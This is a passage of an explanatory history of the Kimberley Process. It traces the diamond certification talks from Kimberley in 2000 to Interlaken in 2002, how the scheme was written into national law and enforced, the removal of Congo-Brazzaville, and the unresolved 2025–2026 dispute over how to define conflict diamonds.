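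De Beers could also expect to do well under the new rules, since its mines in Botswana, Namibia and South Africa would have no trouble getting certificates. One South African jeweller told Espelund that he dealt with the problem of blood diamonds by buying only from De Beers, and that the certification scheme was a good selling point. Bone admitted that the company had commercial as well as moral motives and said the two could not be separated. He said, for example, that skilled people would not want to work for an unethical company.

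The timing suggests that De Beers was not after this advantage from the start. In December 1998, Global Witness proposed a certificate for every diamond. De Beers could have agreed at once if it had seen a commercial opportunity, but it defended its record instead. Yearsley, who had no reason to flatter the company, remembered it ignoring the problem and taking the lead only after management realised that its image was at stake.

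Leaving Angola also made it harder for De Beers to control supply. As long as it bought most of Angola's diamonds, it could decide when they reached the market. Once it stopped, other dealers could buy them, and an Israeli firm soon took its place. This helps to explain why De Beers came to prefer rules for everyone. Bone said that action by a whole industry worked much better than action by one company.

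How much De Beers stood to gain from controls depends on the size of the illicit trade, which is disputed. If conflict diamonds were only 4 per cent of world supply, shutting them out would have raised prices only slightly. If a fifth of all diamonds were illicit, and certificates could stop most of them, the gain would have been large. But certificates would not have kept out legal competitors, since mines in Russia, Canada or Australia could get them as easily as De Beers could.

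The sceptical reading also does not easily explain why the dealers and manufacturers in Antwerp voted for certificates. Many of them bought stones outside De Beers' system and had good reason to resist a plan that would strengthen the company's hold on supply. They had much less to gain than De Beers from scarce rough diamonds, but they would have suffered just as badly if people had stopped buying diamond rings.

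## How did the talks get from Kimberley in 2000 to Interlaken in 2002?

Formally, the talks grew out of the Panel's proposal for a conference of experts, which the Security Council endorsed in resolution 1295 in April 2000. South Africa hosted the conference as a "technical forum" on 11 and 12 May in Kimberley, where the country's diamond industry began.

South Africa had started a month before the Panel reported, though, and for its own reasons. Pretorius (2011), in *Polylateralism as Diplomatic Method*, writes that African mining ministers met in Cape Town in February 2000 and asked South Africa to coordinate a joint response to the threat from the conflict diamond campaign and to organise a conference of ministers. Pretorius worked in the South African secretariat that ran the talks, so she could draw on its archives, but she tends to see events from the South African government's point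 of view.

The Panel may still have influenced the plan. One of its members was South African, and Stanlake Samkange, who helped draft its report, represented the UN at Kimberley. Most likely the Council endorsed a meeting that South Africa was already arranging, and the endorsement helped persuade governments outside Africa to come.

### Who came to Kimberley, and what did they want?

Phumzile Mlambo-Ngcuka, South Africa's minister of minerals and energy, called the meeting. Pretorius lists nine governments as attending: Angola, Botswana, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana, Namibia, South Africa, Belgium, Britain and the United States. Smillie adds Canada, and notes that Belgium sent its foreign minister, Louis Michel. Russia, India and Switzerland stayed away from the first meetings. Industry participants included De Beers, Antwerp's Diamond High Council and ASCorp, Angola's only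 legal diamond buyer. The campaign groups Global Witness, Partnership Africa Canada, Oxfam and Fatal Transactions also attended.

Above all, the southern African producers wanted people to keep buying diamonds. Botswana produced $1.8 billion worth in 2000, more than any other country. The producers also wanted the countries that traded, cut and bought diamonds to share the work of controlling them. Otherwise, African exporters would have paid for new controls while dealers in Antwerp and New York carried on as before. South Africa was well placed to argue this because it mined, cut and sold diamonds and was home to De Beers.

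The delegates chose certificates, with checks when a parcel left one country and when it entered another. They considered and rejected banning small-scale digging in riverbeds, identifying stones by their chemistry, and making shops provide a document for every diamond. Africa Energy & Mining's *Steps to Curb "Dirty Gems"* (2000) describes the most radical proposal, an "ethical standard committee" with a representative in each producing country who would have published figures on production and trade and controlled the issue of certificates. According to Pretorius, the industry was to help pay for the committee. Over the next two and a half years, governments gradually dropped every part of this proposal except the figures.

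### Why was one country's certificate not enough?

In resolution 1306, on 5 July 2000, the Security Council tried the approach it had used for Angola and banned all rough diamonds from Sierra Leone until the government had a working certificate. Belgium, Britain and the United States sent a joint mission to help design one, and legal exports resumed in October. But Smillie describes the Angolan and Sierra Leonean certificates as essentially arrangements with Belgium. Outside Belgium and Israel, customs officers in most importing countries had never heard of them.

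A bigger weakness was that the rebels still held Sierra Leone's best diamond areas and could send stones out through its neighbours. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Urges States to Implement Measures to Weaken Link Between Diamond* (2000), Bangladesh's delegate made this point at the General Assembly that December, saying that one country's certificates "mattered little", however secure they were.

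Suppose that rebels in Sierra Leone's Kono district dig up a diamond in November 2000, a month after the new certificate came into use. They cannot get a certificate, so they send the stone across the border to Liberia. An importer in Antwerp then declares that it was mined there. Belgium requires this declaration, but nobody verifies it, and Liberian diamonds don't need a certificate. The import is still illegal, because resolution 1306 covers stones that arrive indirectly. But to stop it, a customs officer would have to prove that the stone came from Sierra Leone, which he has no way to do.

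Dealers were making false declarations like this on a huge scale. In 1999 Liberia officially exported $0.9 million of rough diamonds, while Belgium recorded imports of $298.8 million from Liberia, according to figures that Smillie compiled. De Beers estimated that Sierra Leone's rebels sold $70 million of diamonds that year, so most of these stones cannot have come from them. Smillie thinks many of the stones never passed through Liberia, and that dealers used its name to hide diamonds of all kinds, including stolen stones and stones hidden from tax authorities. The rebels' diamonds were a small part of an illicit trade that already had routes and buyers.

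In 2001 the Council banned all rough diamonds from Liberia. Smillie reports that this effectively closed the Liberian route, but that Sierra Leone's rebels kept mining and selling. An importer only had to write another country's name on the form. Belgium recorded $58 million of diamond imports in 1999 from Gambia, which has no diamonds, and $224 million in 2001 from Congo-Brazzaville, which mined few or none. If the Council had banned these countries one by one, dealers would have switched to another each time.

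Certificates from every mining country would not have closed the gap either. A courier could have carried the Kono diamond to a trading centre with weak controls, where a dealer would have sold it on with a local invoice. This had been happening in Switzerland's free trade zones until a UN report exposed it in December 2000 and the Swiss began to monitor the zones. If only mining countries had to issue certificates, the next customs officer would have no reason to ask for one. So every country that exported rough diamonds had to certify them, even if it had only bought them from elsewhere. The negotiators took almost two years to agree on this.

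### Would it be a treaty?

The Kimberley meeting set up a working group, which met in Luanda, London and Windhoek between June and September 2000. Mail & Guardian's *War mongers snub blood diamond indaba* (2000) reported that Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, both at war over diamonds, did not attend the Windhoek meeting. The group proposed minimum standards for national certificate systems, under which mining countries would issue certificates of origin and trading countries would issue "certificates of legitimacy" for stones they re-exported.

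The group also wanted countries to refuse polished diamonds from any state that stayed outside the scheme. This would have put heavy pressure on cutting centres such as India, but negotiators dropped the proposal. Pretorius explains that most of the countries at war had no polishing industry, and that negotiators found it easier to manage rough diamonds alone.

Ministers and officials from 17 governments discussed these proposals in Pretoria on 21 September. They included Liberia, and Burkina Faso, which the Panel had accused of protecting UNITA's sales. South Africa's ambassador to the UN circulated their statement in Kumalo (2000), *Letter dated 21 November 2000 from the Permanent Representative of South Africa*. The ministers wanted a simple scheme that would not overburden governments or the industry, especially smaller producers. The Kimberley proposal for a committee with a representative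 in each producing country had become a proposal for an intergovernmental monitoring body. The ministers agreed only that this "should be investigated".

Britain wanted to go further, with a treaty under the UN, and in October it invited 36 governments to a conference in London. Pretorius describes this as an attempt to take the talks over from the southern Africans, and says that South Africa and Russia sent only observers. There was probably some rivalry, but this account is a little one-sided, because South Africa and the other governments at Pretoria had publicly welcomed the London conference a month earlier. The governments in London dropped the idea of a treaty. In their press release, *London Conference Tackles Global Diamond Certification* (2000), they spoke of building on the "South Africa-led Kimberley process".

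Like Britain, the European Commission and Egypt wanted a treaty, and the campaigners wanted legally binding rules. Russia and Angola wanted each country to set up its own system to suit its circumstances, and most governments, including the African producers, preferred a political commitment. Their main argument, that a treaty would take years to negotiate and years more to ratify while the wars went on, was strong and won fairly early. They also argued that a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, but this was a weak argument, since a voluntary scheme would also cover only those who joined.

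### What did the General Assembly ask for?

On 1 December 2000 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 55/56 without a vote. The Assembly asked the governments in the Kimberley Process to bring in more countries, draw up detailed proposals for a certification scheme, and report back by its next annual session.

The governments already in the talks had largely written this mandate themselves, as Kumalo told the Assembly when he introduced it. They wanted a "simple and workable" scheme based mainly on national systems that met agreed minimum standards. They also called for transparency and for compliance arrangements that respected national sovereignty.

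Governments and campaigners with different priorities could all find something to support in this text. France, speaking for the European Union, suggested an international mechanism to monitor the trade. India warned against putting too great a burden on governments and businesses, and Australia wanted to be sure the scheme respected world trade rules. Campaigners could later cite the text's wording on transparency and compliance, and Russia and China could cite its wording on sovereignty.

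### How did the negotiators produce a text?

The enlarged talks ran from February 2001 to November 2002.

| Meeting | Main result |
|---|---|
| Windhoek, February 2001 | A timetable, and a task force to prepare papers |
| Brussels, April 2001 | A model certificate for mining countries |
| Moscow, July 2001 | The first outline of a complete scheme |
| London, September 2001 | Negotiation of the first full draft |
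| Luanda, October 2001 | Agreement on most of the draft |
| Gaborone, November 2001 | Ministers endorse the proposals |
| Ottawa, March 2002 | Compromises on statistics, trade law and reviews |
| Interlaken, November 2002 | Governments adopt the scheme |

Progress was slow at first. Smillie says delegates at the Brussels meeting spent almost two hours on the closing statement. The draft said there was "broad consensus" on what a certificate should contain. Delegates from the United States, the European Commission, Russia and Australia objected that their governments had not authorised them to agree to anything, so the delegates settled for "emerging consensus".

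In Brussels, a working group drew up a detailed model certificate, which is attached to the Kimberley Process' *Final Communique* (2001), so Smillie's complaint that the first seven meetings produced no substantive paper is slightly unfair. The model used the same paper size as the Angolan and Sierra Leonean certificates and had three parts, all with the same serial number. The main part described the parcel, including its country of origin, weight and value. The importing authority would stamp the second part and send it back to the exporter, as Belgium was already doing with Angola. The third part was a seal on the box that would tear when anyone opened it. This tied the certificate to a particular parcel, so nobody could use a genuine certificate for different stones.

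The model did nothing about re-exports, however, and the delegates noted that such certificates would concern only mining countries.

In Moscow, the European Commission's delegate presented a paper called "Essential Elements", which covered the whole scheme. Almost everyone disliked some part of it, according to Smillie, but from then on the delegates had a text to amend.

The next meeting opened in London on 11 September 2001, but the delegates broke off that day because of the attacks in New York and Washington, and ran out of time to go through the whole draft. Afterwards the secretariat collected comments and, with help from a British official, wrote a new version without the square brackets that diplomats put around disputed words. The chairman, Abbey Chikane, a businessman who headed the South African Diamond Board, sent it out as his own view of where the delegates agreed. A government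 that disliked a passage now had to say so openly. At Luanda the delegates agreed on most of the new draft.

### Who would have to issue certificates?

At the Moscow meeting, the World Diamond Council proposed that mining countries issue certificates and that trading countries rely on warranties, in which each dealer guarantees on the invoice that the stones are not conflict diamonds. The proposal suited the trading and cutting countries, which wanted to keep the burden on the mining countries.

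The mining countries objected to the suggestion that dealers in Antwerp were more trustworthy than their own. Their objection was also right in practice, because a warranty depends on the honesty of the dealer who gives it, and the dealer who buys the Kono diamond has a strong incentive to lie. The governments at Moscow agreed in principle that every member would certify its exports and that warranties would supplement certificates, not replace them.

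The United States held out longest against certifying its own exports. At Luanda it was the only government to enter a formal reservation on this point. It withdrew the reservation at Gaborone, but in February 2002 a Treasury official told a Senate committee that the country would apply the rules only to imports. Pretorius says the United States gave way only after the Ottawa meeting.

Meanwhile, the US Congress was pressing other countries to certify their diamonds. On 28 November 2001, the day before ministers met in Gaborone, the House of Representatives voted 408 to 6 for a bill to restrict diamond imports from countries outside a global certification system. The Senate did not pass it. But Americans bought nearly half the world's diamonds, and the vote showed other governments that they could lose access to that market if the talks failed.

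In September 2001 the European Commission's delegate announced that he alone would speak for the European Union's members, and that they could not require certificates from one another because they formed a single market. He said that requiring them would be like asking California to certify goods bound for New York. Many African delegates thought his position treated a security matter as ordinary trade, and Pretorius writes that the dispute threatened for a while to derail the talks.

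They eventually accepted that the Union could enforce the scheme without internal border checks. The concession meant that a diamond smuggled into Greece or Italy could go on to Antwerp without a certificate. Belgium also risked losing its own controls, because the Commission had suggested that they broke EU rules and should go.

### Who would check that governments kept their word?

The campaigners wanted independent experts to inspect every country's system regularly. In September 2001, 180 organisations argued in a petition that self-regulation would not work, because too many governments and companies had already shown they could not be trusted. The Belgian figures for Liberia and Gambia supported this argument, since even Belgium, which had some of the strictest rules, had recorded these imports for years without stopping them.

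Russia and China led the opposition, arguing that foreign inspectors would infringe their sovereignty. Other governments worried about the cost, and some feared that one or more countries could use an inspection body to take control of the diamond trade. The negotiators at Gaborone agreed on a provision so weak that the campaigners insisted on a written statement that they did not support it.

Before the next meeting, in Ottawa, the campaigners accepted that a country could refuse an inspection visit and that governments would choose the inspectors, and they did not ask for places on the inspection teams. These were large concessions, but they made little difference. Smillie describes two ugly arguments at the meeting between the campaigners and nearly everyone else. The final wording allowed a review only if there were "credible indications of significant non-compliance" and the country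 concerned agreed.

The argument from sovereignty was not very convincing by then, because a visit that a government is free to refuse does not override its authority. The two sides still disagreed about whether visits should be routine. If inspectors went everywhere, a government that turned them away would look as if it had something to hide. Governments would be slow to propose visits that were made only after an accusation, since each one would be an insult. Pretorius says the compromise allowed the campaigners to withdraw their formal reservation, although they also handed Chikane a letter of protest.

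The campaigners did better on statistics. They wanted every country to publish its diamond production and trade, so that anyone could compare one country's exports with another's imports, as Smillie had done to find the gap between Liberia and Belgium. Russia strongly resisted, because it treated diamonds as a strategic mineral and kept the figures secret. Other governments worried about revealing business secrets. The statistics also posed technical difficulties, because countries valued stones differently and could count the same parcel again each time a dealer re-exported it.

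A working group led by Canada found a compromise that the Ottawa meeting accepted. Governments would report trade figures every three months and production figures every six, within two months of the end of each period. But Russia had to change its secrecy law before it could supply its figures, and did so only at the end of 2004.

The negotiators also argued about who would run the scheme. At Gaborone, Russia had every mention of a secretariat removed from the text. The European Commission then calculated that coordination would take 214 working days a year, about one person's job. The campaigners doubted this estimate and wanted a central office because they thought the system was too complex to run without one. But Russia and the United States worried about the cost and about officials acquiring powers of their own. At Ottawa, the governments decided to divide the work among themselves.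 The chair later rotated among countries, each providing its own staff.

### Did world trade rules allow it?

Members of the scheme would refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside it. This looked like discrimination under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which normally require a country to treat all other WTO members alike. Japan and the United States were particularly concerned, and Canada wanted the WTO to endorse the scheme.

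Switzerland thought asking the WTO for permission was the greater risk, because a refusal would probably have ended the scheme. At Ottawa, it argued that the scheme was open to every country and that all the main diamond traders were already taking part, so few were left to complain. It also pointed to the security exceptions in trade law. Participants accepted this and decided to deal with a challenge if one came. According to JCK, Chikane said the scheme was ready to launch. Several governments were still nervous, and eleven later asked the WTO for a waiver.

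### How much say did companies and campaigners have?

Pretorius, who saw the talks from the secretariat, describes governments as firmly in control, while Smillie writes that governments, industry and campaigners took part on an equal basis. Governments met on their own before and after each full session. They admitted only two campaign groups, Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada, as full participants, and only the World Diamond Council for the trade. The Council also had a seat on the task force that prepared the meetings, while the two campaign groups were only observers on it.

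The two accounts are compatible because campaigners could speak freely in the full sessions, but governments had often settled their positions beforehand. Smillie also recalls that as many as 20 campaign groups attended some of the early meetings, although Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada did most of the formal speaking. Campaigners gained more influence after Gaborone, because governments handed the hardest questions to small working groups. Global Witness sat on the working group for monitoring, and Partnership Africa Canada sat on the one for statistics.

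The diamond trade got less than it had expected. It had just drafted a model law with American legislators, and Pretorius recalls its delegation arriving in Windhoek in February 2001 and announcing that it was ready to take charge. But the governments wanted an agreement among themselves and did not adopt the trade's plan. The trade did get its system of warranties into the scheme. For much of the talks it resisted letting outsiders verify the warranties, but it had agreed to this by the end of the Gaborone meeting.

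Pretorius also suggests that Britain and Canada may have used their national campaign groups to raise issues that ministers could not have raised without straining relations with African producers. She infers this from how closely the groups worked with their governments, but that closeness does not show which side was using the other.

### Why did every government have a veto?

The negotiators decided by consensus, so in practice any one government could block a proposal. This largely explains why the monitoring rules were so weak. A large majority might have accepted a secretariat or regular reviews, but Russia and China could refuse.

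Taiwan handled about 8 per cent of the world trade in rough diamonds and was a WTO member in its own right. Some governments wanted it in the talks, but China threatened to walk out if it came. The governments at Interlaken therefore defined a participant as a state or a regional economic organisation, and left the question of Taiwan for further discussion.

On 12 December 2002, three weeks before the scheme began, Chikane announced that members could, in the meantime, trade with any "rough diamond trading entity" that met all the requirements. This let Taiwan's dealers keep trading under the rules without anyone calling Taiwan a state.

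China also wanted a committee to examine each applicant's credentials, which Smillie believes was a way to keep Taiwan out. The campaigners also wanted screening, but because UN investigators had accused some governments of trafficking in conflict diamonds. The United States wanted the scheme open to every government. The American position prevailed at Interlaken, and any government that said it was willing and able to apply the rules could join.

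Majority voting might have produced stronger rules, but the scheme would probably have lost members. Russia was the second-largest producer of diamonds by value. If it had left, other countries would have had to either refuse its diamonds or accept them without certificates. If they accepted them, dealers could have passed off almost any stone as Russian, as they had earlier passed off stones as Liberian. Because the scheme was meant to cover every exporter, losing a country that size would have weakened it more than a weak clause on inspections.

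### What happened at Interlaken?

Thirty-six states and the European Community, representing its 15 members, met at Interlaken in Switzerland on 5 November 2002. They adopted the certification scheme and agreed to start applying it together on 1 January 2003. Nobody signed anything, and Smillie recalls that a government became a participant when its delegate raised a hand. By then the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone that had prompted the talks were over.

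DW's *Diamond Scheme Nears Completion Amid Skepticism* (2002) quotes Switzerland's economics minister, Pascal Couchepin, as saying that the scheme was "only partial" and that sovereign governments had to trust one another. He said public opinion would punish anyone who cheated. But the public would first have to find out about the cheating, and the governments had just declined to create regular inspections that might have exposed it. The campaigners said in a joint statement that without such inspections the scheme remained "open to abuse".

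The campaigners accepted the text anyway. According to Smillie, almost everyone in the room disagreed with some part of it, and the campaigners had to choose between a weak agreement and walking out. He thinks a walkout would probably have destroyed the talks and led to the consumer campaign that the industry feared, hurting miners and polishers in poor countries. Privately, though, the campaigners made their support conditional on progress with monitoring and statistics.

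## How did the certification scheme become a closed trading club?

The governments at Interlaken adopted a text known as the core document, which was not legally binding and listed what each participant "should" do. But governments then wrote the scheme's rules into their own legislation, so by the end of 2003 a dealer in Antwerp or New York who imported rough diamonds from a country outside the scheme was breaking the law.

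The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) includes the core document as an annex. Anyone can therefore compare what the governments promised one another with what the EU, which included Antwerp and London, then required of its traders.

### The certificate, the container and the controls at home

The core document requires a Kimberley Process certificate for every shipment of rough diamonds that leaves a participant. The certificate has a unique number and dates of issue and expiry. It names the exporter and importer and gives the number of parcels, their weight in carats and their value in US dollars. It must also be hard to forge. The EU wanted a banknote printer to produce its version, with ultraviolet fibres in the paper and inks that react to the chemicals forgers use to remove writing.

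The issuing government certifies only that the diamonds "have been handled in accordance with the provisions" of the scheme. This is weaker than a certificate of origin, because the form need not name a country of origin unless all the stones came from the same one. A dealer who mixes Angolan and Russian diamonds can get a valid certificate that names neither country. Nobody could reliably sort such a parcel by origin afterwards, so the negotiators settled for a chain of certificates, in which each exporting country vouches that the stones entered its trade legally.

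The diamonds must travel in a tamper-resistant container, so that nobody can swap them for others on the way.

Each participant must also have internal controls "designed to eliminate" conflict diamonds from its imports and exports. It has to pass any laws it needs, set penalties, collect trade figures and choose the authorities that will handle certificates. The core document leaves most practical details to an annex of recommendations. These include licensing every miner and dealer, making dealers keep daily records for five years, and routing cash purchases through banks. Countries where rebels may be mining diamonds are "encouraged" to tell the other participants which areas are involved.

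These optional measures matter most near the mines. The container protects a parcel between Luanda and Antwerp, but it cannot show how the stones got to Luanda. Angola's certificates had the same weakness in the 1990s.

### One shipment from Freetown to Antwerp

Suppose an exporter in Freetown, Sierra Leone, sells a parcel of local rough diamonds to a dealer in Antwerp for $2 million in late 2003. He takes them to the government's exporting authority, which should ask him to declare that they are not conflict diamonds. Officials fill in and validate the certificate, then seal the parcel in its container. They also email the certificate number, weight, value and importer's name to the importing authority in Antwerp, although the core document only recommends this step.

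In Antwerp, the importer must submit the container and the certificate together to the Belgian authority. EU law allows the import only if a participant's authority has validated the certificate, the seals are intact and the certificate clearly identifies the consignment. Officials can compare the certificate with authenticated samples of Sierra Leone's certificates, stamps and signatures, which the European Commission must supply. In 1998, Belgium asked Angola for a list of signatures and waited months without an answer.

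The officials may open every container or choose which to open based on risk. If everything matches, they confirm the import on the certificate within ten working days. If something is wrong, they detain the shipment, but they can release it once the importer has corrected an honest mistake.

Finally, the Belgian authority sends Sierra Leone a confirmation with the certificate number, the number of parcels, the weight and the names of the importer and exporter. Sierra Leone can check these details against its own records, which would expose a forged certificate or an altered weight.

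If the dealer then mixes the stones with others and sells some to Israel, he needs a new EU certificate. To get it, he must give the Belgian authority conclusive evidence that the stones entered the EU lawfully, unless he belongs to an approved trade organisation, in which case a signed declaration is enough. To be approved, an organisation must make its members guarantee every sale in writing and have independent auditors check their records. It must also expel serious offenders and publish their expulsion. Being able to sign a declaration instead of producing evidence gave dealers a practical reason to belong to an organisation that could punish them, which Antwerp's voluntary register had not done. But the system still relied heavily on what dealers declared and guaranteed.

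### From one seller's stones to every outsider's

The 1998 ban required a certificate only for Angolan diamonds, so smugglers could evade it by claiming their diamonds came from another country. The core document closes this gap by barring participants from trading rough diamonds with any country outside the scheme, even a peaceful, well-run one.

Under the old ban, customs officers had to prove that a parcel declared as Gambian had really come from Angola. Under the new rule, they only have to check whether Gambia is a participant and whether its government has issued a certificate. If Gambia is not a participant, they can refuse the parcel without knowing where the stones came from. Certificates from a participant go into its export figures, so if Gambia joins, other governments can ask how a country with no mines exports so much.

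The rule also gives governments a reason to control their own diamond trade, because a state that loses its membership loses legal access to every member's market. The 1998 ban put no such pressure on the countries that UNITA's diamonds passed through.

However, the scheme restricts trade only in rough diamonds. A country outside it can still polish its stones and sell them to members without a certificate. Sealed shipments may also pass through a member's territory, as long as nobody opens them.

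### How a political commitment gained legal force

Joining is voluntary, but a country that joins has to put the minimum requirements into its national law, according to *The Kimberley Process*, from the Antwerp industry body AWDC. The EU's regulation, adopted on 20 December 2002, was directly binding in all fifteen member states. It banned importing rough diamonds without a participant's certificate and exporting them without an EU certificate. The authorities could issue an EU certificate only for stones that were actually going to another participant.

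Member states set the penalties, as they had for the Angolan ban, but the penalties now had to be able to strip offenders of any profit. The new regulation again prohibited taking part in evasion only when it was done "knowingly and intentionally", but it also required providers of related services, such as shippers, to take care that the trade they served was lawful.

The EU regulation defined participants as the countries listed in an annex, which the Commission could change based on information from the scheme's chair. A decision by an informal group of governments could therefore bind customs officers across the EU without a new vote by ministers. The Council of the European Union later widened the definition to include any "WTO-member or separate customs territory" that met the requirements, which let the EU list Taiwan without calling it a state.

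US President George W. Bush signed the Clean Diamond Trade Act on 25 April 2003. The Act required the president to prohibit the import and export of rough diamonds that had not passed through the scheme's controls. Offenders faced civil fines of up to $10,000, and deliberate offenders could go to prison for up to ten years. Most diamonds reached Americans as polished stones or jewellery, which the Act did not cover.

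The UN Security Council expressed strong support for the scheme on 28 January 2003, in resolution 1459. It did not use its Chapter VII powers, so the resolution did not oblige any state to join or to stop trading with outsiders. But the resolution helped governments present the scheme as part of the UN's work for peace rather than as a cartel. In May, the World Trade Organization granted a temporary waiver to the governments that had requested one, which let them refuse outsiders' diamonds without breaking WTO rules.

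### The first seven months

The participants had agreed to start on 1 January 2003, but many were not ready. The EU had passed its law twelve days earlier and suspended the main import and export controls until the Council decided to apply them. The United States did not yet have a law. If governments had strictly enforced the ban on trade with outsiders from the first day, they might have had to stop trading with some of their most important partners.

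At their first plenary meeting, in Johannesburg at the end of April, the participants gave governments that were behind until the end of July to show that they met the requirements. Until then, a government had only needed to say that it could apply the rules. Now a committee would check whether it had the laws and certificates it claimed to have. On 29 July, two days before the deadline, Bush signed the order putting the American controls into effect.

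Membership changed often enough that customs officers needed up-to-date lists. By 8 May the EU had amended its regulation five times, according to the consolidated text from the Council of the European Union. At the end of July the participants settled the list, and governments that had not qualified lost access to the participants' markets.

The diamonds that dealers already owned had no Kimberley certificates, and many had been through several countries. The EU allowed its members to certify existing stocks, and let authorities approve other stones that had been in the EU legally when the controls began. Making dealers prove where they had obtained every old stone would have been impractical, but these rules amounted to an amnesty for any of UNITA's diamonds that were already in Antwerp under another country's name.

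### What a state gains by joining

A hypothetical example shows why a state with no rebels might pay for these controls. Suppose it exports $100 million of rough diamonds a year and would have to spend $6 million a year to license miners, inspect parcels and issue certificates. If it stays outside the club, it can sell some stones at full price to buyers in other non-member countries, but it can sell the rest only through smugglers, at a 20 per cent discount.

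For simplicity, assume that the state has to sell a share of its stones at a discount, equal to the club's share of the world market. If the club buys half the world's rough diamonds, the state sells $50 million of its stones at a 20 per cent discount and loses $10 million. In general, staying outside costs the state $20 million multiplied by the club's market share.

| Club's share of the market | Yearly loss from staying outside | Yearly cost of compliance | Net gain from joining |
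|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $6 million | −$4 million |
| 30% | $6 million | $6 million | $0 |
| 60% | $12 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| 95% | $19 million | $6 million | $13 million |

Below 30 per cent, the state does better by staying outside. Above that, each new member makes joining more attractive for those still outside. The real discount would probably rise faster than this as outside buyers became fewer, because those left would face less competition. But the state could polish its diamonds at home and sell them to anyone, which limits the discount.

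The countries that negotiated the Kimberley Process already represented "practically all international trade in rough diamonds", according to the EU regulation. The scheme therefore started near the bottom row of the table and did not have to grow through the difficult early stages, provided its members really did refuse to trade with outsiders.

The sums differ for small exporters and for countries that profit from smuggling. A country that exports only $10 million of diamonds would lose at most $2 million outside the club, so it would not pay $6 million to join unless it could run simpler controls or get help with the cost. A country that earns $10 million a year from handling smuggled stones would also lose that income if it complied. If it exported $100 million of diamonds, it would gain from joining and complying only once the club's share exceeded 80 per cent.

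A state might also join and print certificates but skip the controls. If this cost $1 million a year instead of $6 million, the state would save $5 million by cheating. If the club had 95 per cent of the market, being removed for a year would lose the state $19 million, so cheating would stop paying once the chance of removal was above about 28 per cent. If the club had only 30 per cent of the market, a year outside would cost no more than honest compliance, so the threat of removal would not deter cheating.

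A large club can therefore severely punish a member that cheats, but only if the others are willing to expel it. In 2003 it was unclear whether they would do so, because decisions required consensus and a government could refuse an inspection.

### The removal of the Republic of Congo

The Republic of Congo, also called Congo-Brazzaville, was the scheme's first test. Before the scheme began, importers in Antwerp had been using the country's name to disguise diamonds from elsewhere, but the other governments admitted it anyway.

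In mid-2004 a review mission visited Congo and found that it was exporting far more diamonds than it could plausibly have mined, and that the government could not show where the rest came from. On 9 July the scheme's chair, Tim Martin of Canada, announced that Congo was no longer on the list of participants. Participants could no longer buy Congo's rough diamonds or sell it theirs.

The core document has no procedure for expelling a member. But it opens the scheme only to applicants "willing and able to fulfill the requirements", and a country that could not account for its exports clearly did not qualify. The other governments did not have to prove that any particular Congolese stone had paid for a war. After the Fowler Report, by contrast, the Security Council spent months considering evidence about individual governments and punished none of them for helping UNITA.

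The members also handled compliance more discreetly than Fowler had. Under the core document, participants and observers are to keep compliance matters strictly confidential, and a mission's report goes on a restricted part of the scheme's website. But removal from the list was public, and every member's customs service had to act on it.

Congo was a fairly easy case. It was a small participant, the gap in its figures was enormous, and the others could do without its diamonds. The case shows that participants would enforce the rules against a weak country, but not that they would do so against Russia or Botswana. Congo did have to improve its controls before the others readmitted it in 2007.

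The club has since excluded a country at war, the Central African Republic. Members stopped trading its diamonds in 2013, after rebels overthrew its government. They later allowed some exports from areas they considered safe. In November 2024 the Kimberley Process announced the country's full return after what it called a "decade-long ban".

### Rebels but not governments

The core document defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use "to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments". This definition fits UNITA almost exactly. In 1998 the Security Council trusted Angola's government to certify the legal diamonds, and the certification scheme gives every member government the same role.

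The words "or their allies" in the definition cover some governments. The core document cites the Security Council's measures against Liberia, whose government had helped rebels in Sierra Leone. But the definition doesn't cover a government that uses diamond money to attack its own people, or to invade a neighbour without helping rebels there.

In 2008, Zimbabwe's army killed many diggers as it took control of the Marange diamond fields. No rebels were involved, so the stones were not conflict diamonds under the scheme's definition. The participants restricted exports from Marange for a time because Zimbabwe's controls did not meet the scheme's standards, but they could not use the definition to object to the killings. Russia likewise continued to export certified diamonds after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

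Changing the definition of conflict diamonds requires the agreement of every participant. Reformers came close at the New Delhi plenary in 2019, after a three-year review, but failed then and in later years. In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents 15 countries, proposed new wording that the World Diamond Council said had broad support.

The participants discussed the change for five days in Dubai that November and disagreed mainly over whether the definition should cover violence by governments' own armed forces. Australia, Britain, Canada, Switzerland, Ukraine and the EU wanted it to, according to IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025). Many African producers objected that this would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty. The meeting ended without a new definition or a chair for 2026, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody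 Frustrated"* (2025).

Each side had a reasonable concern. Shoppers who hear that a diamond is "conflict-free" probably assume that soldiers did not kill anyone to get it, but the existing definition does not rule that out. African producers had reason to fear that other governments would apply a wider definition selectively, against poorer countries whose diamonds they could easily replace. The Congo case shows how much easier it is to exclude a small exporter than a large one.

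The World Diamond Council blamed a small number of participants for the failure to agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds, according to *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (Parker, 2025). If it meant the Western group, that group has only six participants, but they represent 32 countries because the EU counts as one participant. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, which represents campaign groups, was also disappointed. Its closing remarks, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), began with one piece of good news, about wording on "systematic or widespread violence" that the coalition had been promoting for more than eight years.

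India took over as chair for 2026. By then the scheme had 60 participants representing 86 countries and covered 99.8 per cent of the world's rough diamond production, according to News India Times' *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN* (2026). In November, India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni Harish, argued that international arrangements for natural resources worked best when voluntary and "consensus-based". This suggested India would not try to weaken the veto.

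The definition still had not changed when the next plenary, scheduled for 30 November to 4 December 2026, opened in New Delhi. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reports that the World Diamond Council's president, Ronnie VanderLinden, told delegates on the first day that they did not need another three-year review but "a decision on two words". The African association's members produce about 60 per cent of the world's rough diamonds, according to ANI's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026), so the scheme could hardly adopt a definition they rejected, even without its consensus rule.

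## Which causes mattered most: sanctions, exposure, campaigns or commercial interest?

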